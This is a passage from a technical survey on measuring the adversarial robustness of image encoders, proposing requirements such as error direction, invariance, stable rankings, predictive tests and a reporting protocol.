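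Many label-free measures assess how useful a representation is, rather than how robust it is. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) sorts them into three families, based on the spread of representations across dimensions, the relations between pairs of representations, and the shape of the region they occupy. It finds that the measures' reliability varies with the architecture and training objective, and advises caution. The reliability of label-free robustness measures could vary too, since MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 responded differently to similar finetuning.

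*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) examines whether an attack that aligns an image with a target also produces evidence of that target, a question that also affects the relative quantile. Across six encoders, the rank correlation between alignment and evidence of the target was 0.03. An earlier experiment in the paper found that encoders with higher alignment showed less evidence of the target, but that pattern disappeared with more encoders.

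Adversarially trained encoders scored higher than ordinary ones for evidence of the target. The difference was 2.3 to 2.5 units at the smaller of two budgets and 3.6 to 4.2 at the larger. This seems to fit Petrov and Kwiatkowska's observation that attacks on the finetuned MoCo v2 sometimes add features of the target animal. The comparison used existing encoders that differ in more than their adversarial training, so it can't isolate the cause.

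## What a consistent measure of representation robustness would need

The measures described so far often disagree about which encoder is more robust. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the measures capture different properties, but some comes from faults in the measures. For different research groups to get comparable results, a measure would have to meet at least four requirements. No published paper sets out all four together, so they are a proposal rather than an accepted standard.

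### A defined quantity and a known direction of error

Every published score is an estimate, so a tester should be able to say what it estimates and whether it errs high or low. Robust accuracy meets this requirement because a failed attack can only make the estimate too high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) reports only such upper bounds, which are usually much closer to the true value than the lower bounds from certificates. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives another well-defined quantity, the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A weak attack overestimates that size, so it also makes a network look more robust than it is.

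Among the label-free measures, the universal and relative quantiles also err in a known direction. A weak untargeted attack moves the representation too little, and a weak targeted attack stops too far from its target, so both make the encoder look more robust than it is.

A weak attack can make the estimate of breakaway risk too high or too low, because Petrov and Kwiatkowska define the risk through the perturbation that moves the representation furthest. Suppose an image's representation is (0, 0), another image's is (4, 0), and the largest displacement within the budget leads to (0, 5). That point is 5 from the original and 6.4 from the other image, so the true risk for this pair is zero. A weak attack that reaches only (3, 0) ends up closer to the other image and gives an estimate of 100%. If the largest displacement leads to (5, 0) instead, the true risk is 100%, but a weak attack that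 stops at (1, 0) gives an estimate of zero.

Breakaway risk can also fall when the attacker gets a larger budget, even if the attack is perfect. If a small budget allows only (3, 0) and a larger one also allows (0, 5), the risk drops from 100% to zero. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties that a robustness measure should have. One of them rules this out by requiring that allowing more perturbations never make an encoder look more robust.

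A change to the definition, which none of these papers proposes, would solve both problems. It counts a pair of images if any perturbation within the budget brings the first closer to the second than to its own original:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[\exists\, \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon:\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x')\| < \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\big]$$

A failed attack can then only understate the risk, and a larger budget can't lower it. The attack is also easier to run than the embedding attack because the difference between the two squared distances is linear in $f(x+\delta)$, so the search resembles an attack on a linear head. But each pair needs its own attack, so testing each of 1,000 images against 100 others takes 100,000 attacks instead of 1,000.

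An error can be large even when its direction is known. An upper bound of 100% on robust accuracy holds for every classifier, and two upper bounds can't prove that one encoder is more robust than another. Requiring a known direction is still useful, because it lets later testers correct a score without argument. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack next to the AutoAttack score. For the CIFAR-10 leader in an early version of the leaderboard, the two were 66.56% and 66.58%. Nobody could keep such a record for breakaway risk, because neither a higher nor a lower estimate is clearly better.

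### Invariance to changes that a head can undo

If two encoders support the same classifiers with the same predictions, a measure of their robustness should give both the same score. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix, and suppose someone replaces the encoder $f$ with $Af$. Every linear head on the old encoder has an exact counterpart on the new one:

$$(WA^{-1})\,(Af(x)) + b = Wf(x) + b$$

The two systems give identical outputs on every image, clean or attacked, but Euclidean distances between representations change unless $A$ only rotates or reflects them.

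Stretching one coordinate of the representation space tenfold can change whether an attack counts as a breakaway. Suppose one image's representation is (0, 0), another's is (1, 2), and an attack moves the first to (0, 2). The attacked image is 2 from its original and 1 from the other image, so it counts as a breakaway. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves the other image to (10, 2). The attacked image is still 2 from its original but is now 10 from the other image, so it is no longer a breakaway. The displacement also falls from 89% of the distance between the two clean images to 20%. Yet a head that tests whether the second coordinate exceeds 1 changes its output in both cases. Universal quantiles correct for stretching all coordinates equally, but not for stretching only one.

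A distance scaled by the covariance of the clean representations avoids the problem. If $\Delta$ is the displacement and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, this Mahalanobis distance is

$$d_\Sigma = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$$

Replacing $f$ with $Af$ turns $\Delta$ into $A\Delta$ and $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the two changes cancel. In the example, the stretch also multiplies the first coordinate's standard deviation by ten, so distances measured in standard deviations stay the same.

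The distance also has a direct meaning for linear heads. For a head with one output $u^\top f(x)$, the variance of the output on clean images is $u^\top \Sigma u$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\max_{u}\, \frac{|u^\top \Delta|}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}} = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$$

The Mahalanobis distance is the largest change the attack causes in any linear head's output, measured in standard deviations of that output. The Euclidean distance is the largest change over heads with weights of length 1, but the length a head's weights need to produce a given output depends on how the encoder happens to scale its own outputs.

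This invariance requires inverting $\Sigma$. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers, so $\Sigma$ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and inverting it requires at least 2,049 images. If some coordinates are redundant, no number of images is enough. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes inversion possible but gives up exact invariance. The result also depends on the reference images, so testers can compare scores only if they use the same set.

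The more serious problem is that the distance magnifies changes in directions where clean images hardly differ. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, moving it by 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations, while moving a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 by 2 counts as only two. The first move may be harmless because no trained head uses that coordinate, or an attacker may be able to exploit it.

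One objection to the requirement is that users don't choose freely among all linear heads. They often penalise large weights, and stretching a coordinate tenfold cuts the penalty for using it to a hundredth, so training can produce a different classifier. Image retrieval usually compares distances directly and has no head to undo the stretch. The right invariance therefore depends on the intended use. Extending the same argument to deeper heads would make the requirement too strong. A flexible enough head can undo any smooth, invertible distortion, so the measure could only capture whether two images share exactly the same representation.

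Liu and colleagues require invariance only to rotations, which suits their setting because they assume representations of length 1. They prove that, under this assumption, their Euclidean measure is the square root of their cosine measure, so the two always rank encoders the same way on a given image. They prefer a third measure, DivergenceRadius, which is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all altered versions of an image. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector gets a perfect score on DivergenceRadius, so evaluators also need to check clean accuracy.

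Without such an assumption, the choice of distance can decide the result. AMDIM's lead in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's targeted attacks, for example, depends on the distance used. After only five steps at the smaller budget, AMDIM ranks first by Euclidean distance, SimCLR v2 by the largest change to any coordinate and SimSiam by cosine similarity. The cosine figures aren't adjusted for how similar clean images already were, which may explain part of the difference.

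### Stable rankings

Two estimates of the same quantity should put encoders in the same order. The Kendall correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. It is the number of encoder pairs that both estimates rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

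Fan and colleagues didn't calculate these correlations, but their scores for five pretraining methods under standard linear finetuning (SLF) and adversarial full finetuning (AFF) are enough to calculate them.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SLF and AFF, both under AutoAttack | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SLF and AFF, both under PGD | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PGD and AutoAttack, both with SLF | 1.0 | 1.0 |
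| PGD and AutoAttack, both with AFF | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In these data, changing the finetuning method alters the ranking far more than changing the attack does. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, SLF and AFF rank six of the ten pairs of methods in the same order. Three of the four disagreements involve the encoder from supervised adversarial training. Without that encoder, the correlation for the remaining four methods rises to 0.67.

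However, results for five methods without error bars show very little. If one ranking were random, a correlation of at least 0.2 would occur 41% of the time, and one of at least 0.8 about 4% of the time. Swapping two adjacent methods in one ranking changes the correlation by 0.2, and reversing AP-DPE and RoCL after AFF would raise it from 0.2 to 0.4. Under AutoAttack, AP-DPE gets 25 more of the 10,000 images right than RoCL does. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 1,000 of the images, the standard error of that gap is about 32 images, not counting variation between training runs. The CIFAR-100 results aren't an independent check either, because they come from the same methods and the same research group.

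Rank correlation can also be perfect even when the gaps between encoders change by a large amount. For example, AdvCL's lead over the supervised encoder almost disappears under AutoAttack.

Stability alone does not make a ranking useful, since an alphabetical ranking of encoders would also be perfectly stable. A tester should require stable rankings across random seeds, samples of images and attacks on the same system, but not across tests that measure different things. PGD and AutoAttack estimate the same robust accuracy, so if they disagree, at least one estimate is wrong. SLF tests a frozen encoder, while AFF tests the encoder as a starting point for further training, so a low correlation between their results may be correct.

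### Prediction for tasks the measure has not seen

The main reason to use a label-free measure is to learn about untested tasks, so it should predict robustness on tasks that played no part in its design. Petrov and Kwiatkowska list measures that better predict downstream robustness as an area for further work, and their results show the need for them.

Their tables cover nine encoders without adversarial finetuning, seven based on ResNet-50 and two transformers. Overlap risk and breakaway risk each have a Kendall correlation of −0.06 with the success rate of 50-step impersonation attacks, whereas a useful measure of risk should have a clearly positive correlation. With 3-step impersonation, the correlation for overlap risk is 0.47. Overlap risk therefore seems to predict the success of short attacks, like the one used to estimate it, but not of long ones.

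They argue that label-free robustness is a stricter requirement than robust classification, because the representation has to stay stable as well as the output. If so, some false alarms are acceptable, since an encoder can fail the stricter test and still serve a task well. An encoder that passes the test but fails on the task is a worse problem. After adversarial finetuning, MoCo v3 is close to this case, because its overlap risk is much lower but impersonation is more successful.

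Liu and colleagues report a more successful prediction, though for an easier problem. They altered images with nine common edits, such as JPEG compression and blurring, and measured each image's DivergenceRadius. They then fitted a straight line between radius and accuracy on half of the images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half, with small errors.

This test doesn't show that the measure works on a new task, because it keeps the encoder, the head and the kind of edit the same, and fitting the line requires labels. The relation isn't exact across edits. Defocus blur has the largest radius, and Liu and colleagues say it also causes the largest loss of ImageNet accuracy. That holds for their DINOv2 classifier, but their CLIP classifier loses more accuracy under glass blur (9.4 points) than under defocus blur (8.3 points).

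Robustness to common image edits is also a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Pulfer and colleagues found that frozen DINOv2 with classification and segmentation heads withstood common image processing but not attacks on the task. These attacks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, meaning they typically changed brightness by only about 2.5 of 255 steps. Liu and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations to future work.

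A proper test of prediction would have five steps:

1. Fix the measure, including its distance, attack and reference images, before looking at any task result.
2. Choose at least ten encoders from different training methods. With five, a Kendall correlation must reach 0.8 to be unlikely by chance at the usual 5% level, while with ten, 0.47 is enough.
3. Attack each encoder through trained heads on several tasks, using the strongest attack available.
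4. Fit the relation between measure and robustness on all tasks but one, predict the last, and repeat for each task.
5. Compare the predictions with those from clean accuracy alone and from robust accuracy on a standard dataset.

The last step matters because a label-free measure that predicts no better than an ordinary ImageNet test adds nothing for an encoder that already has an ImageNet score.

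A measure can predict results only for a stated range of tasks and ways of training heads. It cannot cover every possible head, because if an attack moves an image's representation at all, some linear boundary separates the clean and attacked positions.

### One number or a profile

A single robustness score, though convenient for leaderboards and for choosing an encoder, can't rank two encoders correctly for every task if their order depends on the task. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested two robust versions of CLIP's image encoder, FARE and Sim-CLIP, in LLaVA, which combines an image encoder with a language model. Under the most damaging attack, FARE scored higher than Sim-CLIP on describing COCO images (17.91 vs. 14.96), but lower on OKVQA, a set of questions about images (8.08 vs. 12.80).

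Even a measure that uses no head can rank encoders differently depending on the perturbation. Liu and colleagues compared DINOv2 and CLIP encoders of the same architecture and size. The average DivergenceRadius was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP under JPEG compression, but 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP under defocus blur.

Averaging across tasks doesn't help much, because the scores have different units. Belousov and colleagues, for example, scored depth estimates by their error and captions by two text-similarity measures, so any average would depend on arbitrary weights. For a user with one known task, the natural single number is the finished system's score under the strongest attack found. The publisher of an encoder doesn't know the user's task, so it needs to report a profile of scores across tasks.

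The profile should still be as short as possible. Attacks that share a budget and assume the same attacker knowledge estimate the same quantity, so the tester should combine them image by image and report only the worst case. Croce and colleagues cite a criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks instead. Separate entries make sense when the attacker's knowledge, the head or the task differs. Kowalczuk and colleagues provide the clearest case for separating by knowledge, since their DeACL encoder mostly withstood the embedding attack on CIFAR-10 but not the task attack.

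### A minimal reporting protocol

These requirements lead to a short list of what a paper on a robust encoder should report:

1. The exact checkpoint, including which normalisation parameters it uses, and all data, labels and other encoders that went into pretraining.
2. The norm and budget, the image size at which the attack acts, and what the attacker knows.
3. Results with a linear head trained on clean images and with one trained on attacked images, both on the frozen encoder and with full training recipes. Full finetuning belongs in the paper only if it also reports the same finetuning from random weights.
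4. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with at least one attack adapted to the system, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails. The embedding attack gets its own entry.
5. At least three tasks, namely the pretraining dataset, a dataset with different classes, and a task with an output for every pixel.
6. Clean scores, and all the same tests for a matching encoder trained without attacks.
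7. Results from several random seeds, and a public record of which images survived.
8. For any label-free measure, the distance, the reference images, the number of attack steps and the result of a prediction test.

The matching encoder in item 6 is easy to leave out. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench lists only robust models, with no ordinary ones for comparison. In Kowalczuk and colleagues' Cityscapes test, only a comparison with the original encoder's score shows that DeACL finetuning brought no gain under the task attack.

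Repeated runs require the most compute. Retraining heads takes little, but pretraining AdvCL three times would take about 38 GPU-days, based on the GPU time that Zhang and colleagues measured. A group without that much compute can still retrain the heads and rerun the attacks several times, as long as it states that its error bars exclude variation from pretraining.

Items 2 and 4 follow the guidance of Carlini and colleagues, who ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they argue, nobody can refute a claim of robustness. For an encoder, the claim also has to name the heads it covers, which they had no reason to discuss. Carlini and colleagues also call an evaluation "fundamentally flawed" if it doesn't try to design attacks against the specific defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this principle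 to thirteen published defences, using the source code of each to develop attacks against it. Croce and colleagues report that many defences whose developers had tested them with adaptive attacks still failed against new ones.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A private linear head on a public encoder meets neither condition well. Retraining on the same data would give a similar head, so old attacks would probably still work. Extraction is also easy if the classifier returns class probabilities. The difference between two classes' log-probabilities is linear in $f(x)$, and the attacker can compute $f(x)$ from the public encoder. With 512 numbers per representation, 513 suitable queries are enough to recover the weight differences and offsets that determine every prediction. Item 2 should therefore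 include an attacker who knows the head, even if the user plans to hide it.

RobustBench sets fixed budgets, tests models independently and flags cases where AutoAttack may be unreliable. It also marks entries that used extra training data, which would apply to AdvCL because its clustering encoder comes from ImageNet. But it accepts only classifiers, so an encoder must be submitted with a head. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. This rule would exclude the version of RoCL that averages random crops, but not an ordinary encoder with a linear head.

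| | Carlini and colleagues | RobustBench | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Any defence | A complete classifier | An encoder, and systems built on it |
| Perturbations | Those in the defence's threat model | In the maximum norm, 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet; also $\ell_2$ attacks and common corruptions | Nine kinds of common edit |
| Search for the worst case | Attacks adapted to the defence | AutoAttack, plus adaptive attacks from outside testers | Five evenly spaced settings per edit |
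| Tasks | Set by the defence | Classification | Classification and depth estimation |

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to the profile proposed here in its range of encoders and tasks. It tests image encoders from CLIP, robust variants of CLIP, SigLIP2 and BLIP2 under one protocol. Its test images include typographic attacks, which add misleading text to a picture, and ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify natural photographs. Like Liu and colleagues' study, it doesn't search for the worst perturbation within a pixel budget, so it covers item 5 but not item 4.
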